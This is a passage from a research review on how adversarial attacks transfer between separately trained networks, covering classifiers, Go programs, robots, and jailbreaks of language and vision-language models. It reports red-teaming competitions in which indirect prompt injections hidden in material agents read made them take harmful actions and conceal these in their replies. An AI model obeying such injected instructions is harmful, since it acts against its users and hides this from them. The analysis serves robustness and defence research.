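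*Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (2022) comes closest to a published statement of the argument for classifiers. It hypothesizes that moving an image out of its original distribution improves transfer because different models then all struggle to classify it. However, the hypothesis concerns the distribution of images rather than activations, and what an attacker gains by deliberately making an image unusual. It doesn't address whether unusual activations in one network predict weaknesses in others.

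### Changing the activations themselves

All of those attacks changed the features by changing the picture. Gupta and colleagues' proof about two equivalent networks shows why a change made directly to activations need not transfer. They also tested the idea on real networks by training ten ResNet-18 classifiers, which differed only in their random seed and reached about 95% accuracy on small photographs. They then searched for a single perturbation that would make the networks mistake one class for another, either by changing the pictures or by adding numbers to the activations of one layer.

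Image perturbations worked about as well on new networks as on the source network, or slightly less well. Activation perturbations were as successful as image perturbations on the source network but had little or no effect on other networks, apart from occasional transfer at the first layer. Neither allowing larger perturbations nor optimising against up to seven networks at once improved their transfer.

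The proof has a probabilistic version that gives a sense of scale. Suppose the second network computes the same function as the first, but with its H activations randomly rotated. Take the most harmful change of a given size for the first network and apply it to the second. The fraction of the harm that survives averages zero, because the change helps as often as it hurts, and its typical size is about

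√(2 / (πH)).

For the 64 units in the last layer of the simulated runner, this is 0.10. A direction that ruins one network's performance would have about a tenth of the effect on a rotated copy, and half the time the effect would have the opposite sign.

If the narrower account of the robot games is right, the harmful direction would therefore be of little use against another robot. The adversary could still beat that robot if the adversary's behaviour happened to move the second network's activations in their own harmful direction, as the altered photographs evidently did. Real networks do not differ by a random rotation, as Gupta and colleagues point out, so the figure is only an illustration.

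They found the same pattern in language models. They fed each model a "soft prompt", a sequence of 80 learned vectors used in place of words, which they optimised to produce harmful answers. The soft prompts mostly failed on independently developed models, but transferred well among 13 versions of one Llama 3 model that they had fine-tuned on different data or for different lengths of time. The soft prompts' success on the model they were optimised on varied considerably from run to run, which limits what can be concluded from their failures on other models.

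### Image jailbreaks that did not transfer

Vision-language models, which take pictures and text and answer in text, seemed likely to combine the weaknesses of classifiers and language models. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 of them in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. They optimised a picture to make a model give a useful answer to a harmful request shown with it, and used another language model, Claude 3 Opus, to score the answers for harm and helpfulness.

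The attack worked on every model tested, usually in fewer than 500 optimisation steps. The resulting images had little or no effect on any other model, even when the two models shared an image encoder or a language model, and whether or not the language model had been through safety training. In the terms of the table-tennis example, this is almost perfect method transfer with almost no zero-shot transfer.

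The team also optimised single pictures against groups of eight models. Each picture jailbroke all eight, in roughly the same number of steps as one model needed, and failed on every model outside its group. One attack that works on eight systems is therefore not good evidence of a weakness that a ninth will share. (Pan and colleagues' attack on varied running robots is more convincing for this reason, since it also worked on robots that were not used to train it.)

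Transfer appeared only between very closely related models. A successful attack on the source model scored about 87.5%. When the target started from identical weights and was trained on the same data plus some more, the picture raised the target's score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. A picture optimised on a model after one pass through its training data also partly worked on later versions of that model, but less so as training continued. After three passes the score was about 40%, not much above the roughly 30% without an attack.

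Optimised pictures did not transfer at all between two models that started from identical weights but had different training schedules. For one model, the developers first trained only the component that connects the image encoder to the language model, while for the other they trained that component and the language model together from the start. A picture optimised against eight close relatives of a target model came near the maximum score on that target, unless the target was the one with the different schedule. These results are consistent with the transfer of the adversarial patch to the robot policy OpenVLA, since the patch was developed on OpenVLA's direct ancestor.

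Schaeffer and colleagues say that serious efforts mostly failed to find transferable attacks, not that none exist. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an image-based attack that transfers, and attributes earlier failures to images that fitted the source model too closely. If that is right, the 2024 failures were due to how the researchers searched as well as to the models. They are strong evidence that success on one model does not by itself predict transfer, but much weaker evidence that the models share no weaknesses.

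Text attacks on the same family of models gave a different result. Gupta and colleagues optimised strings against two vision-language models at a time and tried them on 14 others, with no image present. Success on the new models ranged from 0% to 100% for a single string, and tended to be higher when the models shared a language model. How closely related two systems appear can therefore depend on the kind of input an attacker uses.

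### Jailbreaks between language models

Angell and colleagues made the widest comparison of open language models, studying 20 models from three families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They disguised 313 harmful requests in 33 known ways each and gave all 10,329 prompts to every model ten times. A judging model scored each answer from 0 to 1. They measured a prompt's strength on the source model by its average score, and counted the prompt as a success on the target model if any of its ten answers scored at least 0.5.

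A prompt that was strong on one model was generally more likely to succeed on another, and strength predicted success better when the two models represented ordinary text similarly. No pair of very similar models showed weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer.

Angell and colleagues took their prompts from a fixed collection and did not optimise them on the source model, so a prompt may be strong on two models because people had already refined it against many others. They measured transfer with an AUROC, which depends only on ranking and so can be high even if the target model resists nearly all the prompts. They recorded activations only for harmless prompts, to compare the models, so we can't tell from their data whether successful jailbreaks produced atypical activations.

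### Transfer between developers' agents

Agents are language models that can use tools, for example to read email, run code or make purchases. Developers typically train them to predict text first, then use reinforcement learning and other methods to improve how they follow instructions and carry out tasks. In two large red-teaming competitions, members of the public tried to make these agents misbehave.

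*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the first, which the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models about 1.8 million times in 44 simulated scenarios, such as a medical clerk with access to patient records, and caused more than 62,000 policy violations. The average success rate was 5.7% for attacks made directly in conversation and 27.1% for indirect prompt injections, in which the attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

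The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, two of which, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, had not been in the competition. A single attempt produced a violation in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and ten attempts brought this close to 100% for most models. Attacks that beat robust models tended to work on weaker ones, and the same attacks tended to work on models from the same developer. The report describes the high transfer rates as a sign of shared vulnerabilities and warns that different systems could fail together.

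*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives more precise figures from a later competition. An attack had to cause a harmful action to count as a success. In nearly all of the 41 scenarios, it also had to leave no sign of this in the agent's final reply. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

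The team reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The table shows how often attacks found on one model worked on the rest.

| Source of the attacks | Success on other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% on Claude Opus 4.5, over 10% on each of the others |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% on Claude Opus 4.5, 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

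Attacks on the most robust model thus transferred to every other developer's model at a high rate. The true rate may be higher, because many attacks failed when the team repeated them on the model they had originally broken. For the Claude and GPT models, half or more of these repeats succeeded, which is not far from the 44–81% success rate on other developers' models. However, only 44 of the attacks had originally broken Opus 4.5, so a transfer rate of 60% has a standard error of about 7 points, or more if several attacks came from the same person.

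Differences in attack strength could explain much of this asymmetry. For example, 100 attacks might have strengths from 1 to 100, with a robust model falling to any above 95 and a weak one to any above 50. All five attacks that beat the robust model would also beat the weak one, but only five of the 50 that beat the weak model would beat the robust one. The models would then share a weakness, but it might be little more than a tendency to follow forceful instructions from the wrong source. Differences in strength would not explain why models from one developer tended to fall to the same attacks in the 2025 competition, which suggests that some weaknesses are more specific.

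Dziemian and colleagues also found 63 nearly identical attacks, all from one participant, that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Each attack needed only small changes for a new case, so the group is better evidence of a shared weakness than of strict zero-shot transfer. Participants could also see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, which the paper acknowledges may inflate the transfer rates. An attack listed under Opus 4.5 may well have started as an attack on a weaker model, whereas the robot adversaries trained against one victim from the beginning.

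These rates are for models from 2025. Gray Swan has held further rounds, as recently as August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

Neither competition recorded activations, and outsiders could not have done so for the commercial models. Dziemian and colleagues leave open whether monitoring a model's internal representations could catch attacks that its replies conceal. The team has publicly released some of the material for a first study: 95 attacks that worked on Qwen, whose weights anyone can download, but on none of the closed models. The UK and US government institutes hold the full set, including attacks on Qwen that did transfer. If atypical activations predict transfer, the attacks that transferred should produce more atypical activations in Qwen than the 95 that did not.

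The competitions are relevant to reinforcement learning because attacks transferred between agents whose training probably included it. They can't show that reinforcement learning caused the weakness, since every model had also learned from vast amounts of text, much of it presumably the same, and from examples of good answers, and nobody reran the attacks on versions of a model saved before and after its reinforcement learning. The later study's transfer tests compared variants of only one model, Kimi K2. 30% of the attacks succeeded against the variant that reasons before answering and 35% against the one that doesn't, a difference that Dziemian and colleagues tentatively attributed to the reasoning.

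## Why separately trained systems can share a weakness

Attacks that alter pictures or text often work on networks the attacker never used, but changes made directly to activations rarely do, because separately trained networks have no common coordinates. The seventh unit in one robot's network and the seventh unit in another's share only their position. A researcher who sees an attack push that unit out of its normal range in one robot learns nothing about the seventh unit in the other.

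### A rotated network

Suppose a network's last hidden layer has two units, with activations h = (h₁, h₂), and its output is y = h₁ − h₂. In ordinary play h is close to (2, 1), so y is about 1.

A second network is the same except that it rotates this layer's activations by 90 degrees, so that (h₁, h₂) becomes (−h₂, h₁). Its output layer undoes the rotation by adding the two activations instead of subtracting one from the other. For the same observation, its activations are (−1, 2), and y is again 1. The two networks give the same output for every possible observation.

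Now an attacker shows both networks an observation that raises h₂ from 1 to 5 in the first network. The first network's activations become (2, 5) and the second's become (−5, 2). In both networks y falls from 1 to −3, so they fail in the same way, but the second unit is unusually high in the first network and the first unit is unusually low in the second. If the attacker instead adds (0, 4) directly to the activations, y falls from 1 to −3 in the first network but rises from 1 to 5 in the second.

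Researchers can fit a separate model to each network's activations and compare how atypical an observation makes the activations in each. To compare the directions of those activations, they also need a way to translate between the two networks.

Real hidden layers have less freedom than this, because each unit usually applies its own nonlinear function and a rotation would mix the units. But reordering the units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, never changes a network's behaviour. A layer of 64 units has about 10⁸⁹ possible orders, and nothing pushes two training runs towards the same one.

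A weakness that two such networks share must therefore lie in the inputs or situations that both of them misjudge.

### Attacks on inputs and attacks on activations

Adversarial images transfer between classifiers, and jailbreak strings transfer between language models, but image jailbreaks had failed to transfer between vision-language models. To explain this, Gupta and colleagues propose that attacks on the data can transfer, but that attacks on a network's representation (its activations for a given input) transfer only if the two networks' representations line up geometrically.

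Their theoretical setting is a general version of the rotated network, with any invertible matrix Q in place of the 90-degree turn. Adding a vector δ to the activations does the same harm to both networks, whatever δ is, only if Qᵀw = w, which means that the two networks have identical output weights. If Q is a random rotation and R is the fraction of the most harmful attack's effect that survives in the second network, then

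Pr(|R| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−(H − 1)t² / 2),

where H is the number of units. With 64 units, the chance that the effect is even half as large, in either direction, is below one in a thousand. With 4,096 units, the width of three of the language models they attacked, the chance that a tenth of it survives is below three in a billion.

Gupta and colleagues compared pairs of models on 100 ordinary prompts to find out why soft prompts had transferred between fine-tuned versions of one Llama 3 model but had mostly failed to transfer between independently developed models.

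They used two measures. The first is the average cosine between the two models' activation vectors for the same prompt, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The second is centred kernel alignment,

CKA = Tr(KL) / √(Tr(KK) · Tr(LL)),

where K lists the dot products between every pair of prompts in one model and L lists them in the other. A rotation leaves dot products unchanged, so CKA ignores it. The two-unit networks above have an average cosine of 0 and a CKA of 1.

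The fine-tuned models had cosines above 0.9 and CKA above 0.99. Independently developed models had cosines below 0.05, but their CKA ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99. Some of these pairs evidently arranged the prompts in nearly the same pattern while using different coordinates. So the cosine separates the pairs that shared activation attacks from those that did not, and CKA does not. (The highest CKA values may also be inflated. The formula in the paper does not subtract the average activation, and a large component common to all prompts would push the score towards 1.)

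Gupta and colleagues then applied the distinction to vision-language models, in which an adapter turns image features into vectors that the language model takes as input in place of words. They argue that an image jailbreak fails to transfer because each model's adapter is different, which makes the image act like a change to the language model's activations. When they bypassed the image encoder and adapter and optimised the attack directly on the adapter's output, it did transfer.

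The abstract attributes this transfer to representations that are aligned just after the adapter, but in the paper's own measurements, no two models had similar representations of pictures at that point. Models built on the same language model became similar only by the last layer. Perhaps the transfer occurs because the language models respond similarly to a given vector, even if ordinary pictures never produce the same vector in both.

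The theory also risks being circular. A picture counts as data for a classifier but as something closer to activations for a vision-language model, mainly because the attack on the classifier transferred and the attack on the vision-language model did not. The theory needs a way to classify an attack before anyone tests whether it transfers. Alignment could provide one, but Gupta and colleagues describe their similarity measures as heuristics that may not capture what transfer requires. They also tested only models with adapters, not models trained on pictures and text together from the start.

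An adversarial policy works by changing what the victim observes, so it can also work against a second system that misjudges the same observations. Researchers have proposed several reasons why separately trained systems might share this weakness.

### Fragile patterns in the training data

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute adversarial examples to non-robust features, which are patterns in the training data that help a network make predictions but that small perturbations can reverse. Two networks trained on similar data are likely to learn some of the same patterns, even if their architectures differ, so a perturbation that reverses a shared pattern should mislead both.

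In the best-known experiment from "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", researchers train a new network on deliberately wrong labels. They alter a picture of a cat until an existing classifier calls it a dog, then label it "dog". A network trained only on such pictures still learns to classify unaltered pictures correctly, so the alterations must contain information useful for recognising real dogs. This is strong evidence that some alterations exploit patterns in the data and not merely the errors of one network.

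*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) refines the account by arguing that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as more robust ones. If that is right, it may not be possible to remove the fragile patterns from the data without also losing useful ones.

If this explanation is right, transfer should depend mainly on the task and the data. Korkmaz's cross-game result fits it if different Atari games contain related fragile patterns. But similar data can't be enough for transfer, because image jailbreaks failed to transfer even between vision-language models that shared most of their training.

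Atypical activations play no particular role in the account. If a perturbation adds features that the network uses to recognise dogs, the activations could move towards those for ordinary dogs and look quite normal. A policy could fail in the same way if an opponent's posture gave a false but familiar signal, such as one that usually precedes a tackle. Any unusual activations elsewhere in the network would be a by-product of the posture.

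### Overlapping attack directions

Researchers can study shared weaknesses geometrically by counting the independent directions of attack that two models have in common. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, found that the adversarial examples that transferred between two networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, formed a space of about 25 dimensions. Two models' spaces of attacks are more likely to intersect when each space has more dimensions.

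An overlap of that size seems unlikely to be due to chance. MNIST images have 784 pixels, and two flat spaces placed at random in 784 dimensions would share 25 dimensions only if their own dimensions added up to 809. Each model would therefore need around 400 independent attack directions. It is more plausible that something made the two networks vulnerable in related directions, though the overlap doesn't show what that was.

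*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, reports that the same study found two models' decision boundaries to be closer to each other, on average, than the inputs are to either boundary. This helps an attacker. Suppose a picture is 3 units from one model's boundary and 3.5 units from the other's in the same direction. A push of 3.1 units fools only the first model, but a push of 4 units fools both.

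High-dimensional inputs may make shared weaknesses more common. In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) assume that a smooth process generates the data and derive a limit on how robust any classifier can be. They also prove that some perturbations transfer well between different classifiers with low error rates, but this does not guarantee that an attacker who studies one classifier will find such a perturbation.

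*How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) proves, for a simplified problem, that as the number of dimensions grows, a perturbation that pushes one input well past a classifier's decision boundary becomes almost certain to push another input past it too. This result covers transfer between inputs to one classifier, so it could help explain why a single fixed pattern can disrupt a policy throughout an episode, but not why the same pattern would disrupt a second policy.

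Separately trained systems do not always share weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues built a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples failed to transfer between linear and quadratic models, which disproves the hypothesis that any two accurate but fragile models share adversarial examples. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018) finds that many attack directions do not transfer. It shows how to construct directions that transfer from a common kind of neural network to linear classifiers, but directions from linear classifiers need not transfer to the network. High dimensions also can't explain Lim and Soh's results with box-carrying robots, whose observations had only 12 numbers.

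The geometric work conflicts on whether attacks that produce unusual inputs are more likely to transfer between models. *TRS* (2021) proves that accurate classifiers have similar boundaries where data are common, and extends this to attacked inputs only if the attack does not move them too far from normal data. This suggests that an attack that produces very strange inputs should be less likely to transfer. But the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) reports that adversarial examples from sparse regions of the data are more likely to transfer between models trained on the same dataset. That agrees with the hypothesis in *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* that different models all perform poorly on pictures moved out of their distribution.

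The two views are compatible if "transfer" means different things in each. Suppose two classifiers choose among ten classes independently and at random in a region where neither had any training data. Both will be wrong 81% of the time, but they will give the same wrong answer only 9% of the time. An attacker who wants any error would count the 81% as a high rate of transfer, although the classifiers have nothing in common except a lack of training data in that region. It is much better evidence of a common cause when both classifiers make the same mistake.

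### Features packed into too few dimensions

Recent work on superposition connects atypical activations to failure more directly. A feature is a property of the input, such as "contains fur", that a layer represents as a direction. Superposition occurs when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The directions then can't all be perpendicular, so each feature slightly interferes with the readings of others. This interference stays small on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once.

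For example, suppose a hundred other features each overlap a target feature by 0.1, some positively and some negatively. An ordinary input fully activates three of them, which shifts the target's reading by at most 0.3, a shift small enough for the network to learn to ignore. An attacker changes all hundred features by only 0.1 each, matching the sign of each change to the sign of that feature's overlap. The shift is then 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, as if the target feature were fully present. If the signs were random, most of the changes would cancel, and the typical shift would be √100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1.

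The random opponent in the robot games may likewise have activated features in strange combinations whose effects mostly cancelled.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that compress the evidence for several classes into fewer dimensions and then pick the class with the most. The best attack that turns class j into class k changes each input in proportion to

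vᵢ · (w_k − w_j),

where vᵢ is the direction that represents input i, and w_j and w_k are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. Rotating all of these directions together leaves every dot product unchanged. Two networks whose features are rotated copies of each other therefore have exactly the same best attack on the input, even though their activations look different.

Transfer then depends on whether separate training runs arrange their features in the same pattern. Stevinson and colleagues varied only the correlations in the training data.

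| Correlations in the training data | Attacks that transferred between random seeds |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Classes active in pairs | 33% |
| A fixed cyclic order of classes | 98% |

The networks tend to learn arrangements in which features that are often active together interfere little. When features are strongly correlated, there is only one such arrangement, apart from rotations, but uncorrelated data allow many. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

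Few other experiments on transfer change a proposed cause and measure the result so cleanly, but these networks are tiny. The team also trained vision transformers to classify images, with a narrow layer before the output. On a ten-class dataset, the overlaps between classes predicted a perturbation's effect on unrelated classes with a correlation of 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, and 0.16 when it had ten. Networks with different seeds also developed similar patterns of overlap, although the main results for these classifiers concern those patterns, not how often attacks transferred. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

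They also note that such attacks will generally take inputs off the data manifold (the region of input space that natural data occupy), because natural data do not activate features in the combinations an attacker needs. On this account, the attack works partly by producing an atypical combination of activations.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) provides some evidence for this from a ResNet-18 classifier. Gorton and Lewis counted the active features for 100,000 images using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. In the classifier's last stage, the average count rose from 126 for clean images to 351 under PGD, an attack that takes many small gradient steps. It rose only to 128 under the single-step FGSM attack, so a large rise doesn't accompany every attack. Part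 of the rise under PGD may also come from the autoencoder, which could behave oddly on unfamiliar activations.

Gorton and Lewis found that making small networks more robust reduced superposition, and that reducing superposition made them more robust. In ResNet-18 they could test only the effect of robustness on superposition, because nobody has a way to change superposition directly in a real model. They did not test transfer.

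### Converging representations

Separate networks might also share weaknesses because they become more alike. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks are converging on a common statistical model of reality. Part of the evidence is that, as vision and language models get larger, data points that are close together in one are increasingly close together in the other. Rotating a network's representation preserves distances, so networks can converge in this sense without sharing any coordinates.

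If the hypothesis is right, attacks on inputs should transfer more often as models grow. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), apparently another version of the study by Angell and colleagues, reports that the relationship between how similar two models are and the jailbreaks they share grows stronger as models get larger.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that convergence might eventually allow universal attacks on activations. That would require a stronger form of convergence than Huh and colleagues claim, because two models can have the same distances between their representations and still differ by a rotation. An attacker would first need to learn a mapping between the two models' activations.

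Researchers disagree about how much models converge. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence overwhelming but reports no consensus on what models are converging towards. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found higher CKA among language models with random weights (0.864) than among trained ones (0.612), which suggests that much of the similarity comes from the architecture. It also found that the similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input and did not extend to those that turn it into a decision. An attack has to change the decision, so similarity in the early layers may not help much in predicting whether attacks transfer.

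*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that convergence depends on architecture and seems closer to shared statistics of the training text than to a universal representation. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that the original evidence for convergence, overlap between nearest neighbours, is a weak test of agreement. They consider whether representations also converge globally an open question.

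This research mostly concerns large models of images and text, so it is unclear whether a robot's policy with two layers of 64 units, trained on one game, would follow any such trend. The comparisons also use mostly ordinary inputs. Two models could agree on all of these and still respond differently to strange ones, so convergence alone gives no reason to treat atypical activations as a warning.

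### Situations that self-play leaves out

Policies trained by self-play might share a weakness because certain situations never came up in their training. For example, if neither copy of a Go program gains anything by building some shape, few of its training games will contain that shape. Separately trained programs could develop the same gap, since they play the same game in much the same way.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found a cyclic attack that may exploit such a gap. The attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo estimates a high chance of winning until just before the capture. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) showed that a program with a vision transformer instead of the usual convolutional network has the same weakness. They conclude that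 self-play is a likely remaining cause, though they don't rule out a more general problem with deep learning.

Missing experience does not seem to be the whole explanation, because adding it has not fixed the problem. KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from cyclic positions, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo learned to beat the original adversary, but new adversaries still won with variants of the cyclic attack. Tseng and colleagues trained a victim through nine rounds of attack and defence, with the victim playing 18% of its games against the latest adversary. Using a moderate amount of search, the victim still lost 81% of games to a new cyclic adversary.

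The variants look much the same to a human player, so the programs seem to have learned particular rings instead of a general rule for judging rings. Lim and Soh's robots did better after more varied training, but only the human's position could vary in their small world. Training on every kind of ring on a Go board is a much larger task.

The weakness also changes during training. An adversary that beat the latest version of KataGo did well against a version from about a quarter of the way through its training, but not against a much earlier one. Wang and colleagues infer that different versions have their own vulnerabilities, even though they all came from one self-play run.

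Wang and colleagues also compared KataGo's activations on a cyclic position with those on a position where a one-stone difference broke the ring. The activations were similar up to layer 25, then diverged sharply in a few channels of layer 26. Training against the cyclic attack changed the same channels in a similar way. Both positions are presumably about equally unusual for ordinary play, so the result fits the narrower version of step 2, in which the failure depends on a particular direction rather than on the total distance from normal. However, Wang and colleagues did not measure how probable either set of activations was.

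### When atypical activations point to a shared cause

The explanations can all be partly true, but they differ in what an atypical activation would mean.

| Explanation | Where attacks should transfer | Role of atypical activations |
|---|---|---|
| Non-robust features | Between systems with similar tasks and data | A side effect, and possibly absent |
| Overlapping directions in high dimensions | Between accurate systems with large inputs | No clear role |
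| Superposition | Between systems that arrange crowded features alike | Part of how the attack works |
| Converging representations | Between large, capable models | No clear role |
| Gaps in self-play | Between systems that avoided the same situations | A sign of missing experience |

Atypical activations point to a cause that other systems might share only if they result from superposition or gaps in self-play. With superposition, the other system must also have arranged its features in a similar pattern. With gaps in self-play, it must have missed the same situations. One victim's activations can't show whether either condition holds. Under both explanations, atypical activations can also be harmless, like those that the random opponent produced.

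An experiment with the runners in You Shall Not Pass could separate these two explanations from non-robust features. The experimenter would train several groups of runners from scratch, some against ordinary opponents only and others also against bodies lying in random postures that were not optimised to make runners fall. In each group, half the runners would have 64 units per layer and half would have several times as many. The experimenter would then train adversaries against one runner from each group, play those adversaries against the other runners, and score each runner's activations with a model fitted to that runner's own training matches.

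If the weakness comes from experience missing in self-play, practice with the postures should make the runners' activations more typical and also reduce transfer. If it comes from superposition, wider layers should help even without that practice. If the runners rely on a non-robust feature, practice might make their activations look normal without stopping the adversaries from winning or transferring. But practice could also teach the runners to ignore their opponent's body, which would remove the fragile pattern and make a weakness caused by a non-robust feature look like one caused by missing experience.

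A smaller version of the test is possible in Go without training new networks. KataGo's later networks were trained on cyclic positions but still lose in some of them. An experimenter could fit a model to one such network's layer 26 activations from recent self-play, including the cyclic games, and use it to score how atypical the activations are in positions where the network still loses. If those activations now fall within the normal range, the weakness remains even though the activations are no longer atypical, and missing experience can't fully explain it.

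## Measuring and predicting transfer

The explanations for shared weaknesses differ on which pairs of systems an attack should transfer between. To compare them, researchers have to measure transfer the same way for every pair. Predicting transfer before running the attack on the target would also help. A score for how atypical the source system's activations become is one possible predictor, but researchers have already tested alternatives.

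### Success rates and their baselines

Researchers usually measure transfer between classifiers as a proportion. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) uses P for the number of adversarial examples that fool the source model and Q for the number of those that also fool the target, and a natural transfer rate is Q/P. Excluding examples that failed on the source keeps a weak attack from looking like poor transfer. But the target might have misclassified some of the Q inputs even without the attack, so the transfer rate should be reported with the target's error rate on unperturbed inputs.

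Researchers report a policy's win rate or score. A fall in score is hard to interpret without the policy's normal score and the worst score it could get, so Korkmaz's impact measure uses both. Even then, the measure doesn't show that the attack caused the fall.

In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, Wang and Liu (2025) attacked agents in Overcooked, a game in which an agent controls two cooks who make and serve soup. Before a game starts, the attacker makes up to three small changes to the kitchen, such as leaving an onion or a dish on an empty counter. In one kitchen, agents trained by self-play scored 399.5 on average with no changes, 36.1 after random changes, and 5.0 after changes chosen to make them fail. Random changes alone reduced the average score by 91%. A transferred attack that caused the same loss would be no more effective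 than random changes, but it would appear successful in a test without that control.

Wang and Liu included random changes as a control when they tested transfer. They trained five agents with each of two methods, then took changes chosen to harm four of the agents and tested them on the fifth. In all six kitchens, the transferred changes did more harm than random ones but less than changes chosen for the fifth agent itself. This is good evidence of zero-shot transfer between separately trained policies.

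They also tried random changes after discarding any that had often appeared in the agents' ordinary games. These unfamiliar changes did more harm than unfiltered random ones, which supports a link between atypical situations and failure. However, the filter was based on the state of the kitchen, not on activations. The attack also discarded familiar changes in the same way, so we can't tell from this experiment whether attacks that rely on unfamiliar situations transfer better than other attacks.

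The target's own fragility causes a further problem, because a policy that fails easily will fail under almost any transferred attack. *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (2023) argues that a measure of transfer should indicate how useful a source is for attacking a target, independently of how robust the target is. For policies, one way to do this is to compare the transferred attack with an attack built directly on the target:

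retained damage = (Score_control − Score_transferred) / (Score_control − Score_direct),

where Score_control is the target's score under random noise or against an untrained opponent. Suppose a policy scores 90 under noise, 60 under the transferred attack and 20 under the direct one. The transferred attack then retains 30/70, or 43%, of the damage. The figure can exceed 100%, because the direct attack may not be the best one available. One of Lim and Soh's box-carrying robots lost more to a human trained against another robot than to one of its own adversaries.

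How well adversarial examples transfer depends on the source model as well as the target. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) compares classifiers trained by supervised learning with classifiers trained by reinforcement learning. Adversarial examples built on the supervised models cut the accuracy of most targets below 10%, while those built on the reinforcement-learning models left every target above 40%. The paper attributes this difference to reinforcement learning mainly making adversarial inputs harder to find, rather than removing them. Testing with only the reinforcement-learning models as sources would therefore have made the targets look safer than they were.

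*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advises people who test a defence to build attacks on the undefended version of the model, and also to try a strong adversarially trained model or several models at once. This is sensible when the aim is to find any attack that works. It is less suitable for testing whether atypical activations in one system predict vulnerabilities in others, because that prediction starts from whichever system happened to show them. The test therefore also needs source systems that were not chosen for how well their attacks transfer.

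### Thirteen wins in Go

The cyclic attack on KataGo is stronger evidence of transfer than its low success rate against other programs suggests. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary only against KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games when KataGo used enough search to be superhuman. They then played it, unchanged, against two other superhuman Go programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo.

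With so few wins, the usual "plus or minus two standard errors" is unreliable, and an exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval is better. Its lower end for Leela Zero is the win probability p at which eight or more wins would occur only 2.5% of the time:

Σ_{k=8}^{132} C(132, k) p^k (1 − p)^{132−k} = 0.025.

The upper end is the probability at which eight or fewer wins would occur 2.5% of the time.

| Opponent | Wins | Rate | Exact 95% interval |
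|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | 8 of 132 | 6.1% | 2.7% to 11.6% |
| ELF OpenGo | 5 of 142 | 3.5% | 1.2% to 8.0% |

The intervals overlap heavily, so these games give no good reason to think that one program is more vulnerable than the other.

Whether 5% is a lot depends on how often the adversary would win without exploiting anything. It loses to human amateurs, and an amateur's chance of beating a superhuman program in an even game is close to zero. If that chance were 0.1% per game, five or more wins in 142 would happen about once in 2.5 million attempts. Even if it were 1%, which seems far too generous, eight or more wins in 132 would happen about once in 16,000. (The ELF OpenGo result is weaker by this standard, since five or more wins would then happen about 1.5% of the time.)

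Wang and colleagues see the sign of a real exploit in a cycle where the adversary beats the program, the program beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. A strong adversary that won 5% of its games would be much weaker evidence, because it might simply have played well in those games.

The assumption about the baseline still needs checking, because a weak player can sometimes beat a strong program through an unrelated flaw. One of the simple hard-coded opponents that Wang and colleagues tried won almost half of its games as white against a version of KataGo with no added defence, without playing sophisticated Go. The right control would be a similarly weak opponent that does not use the cyclic strategy, playing the same number of games against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. The records of the 13 wins would also show whether each ended with the capture of a ring.

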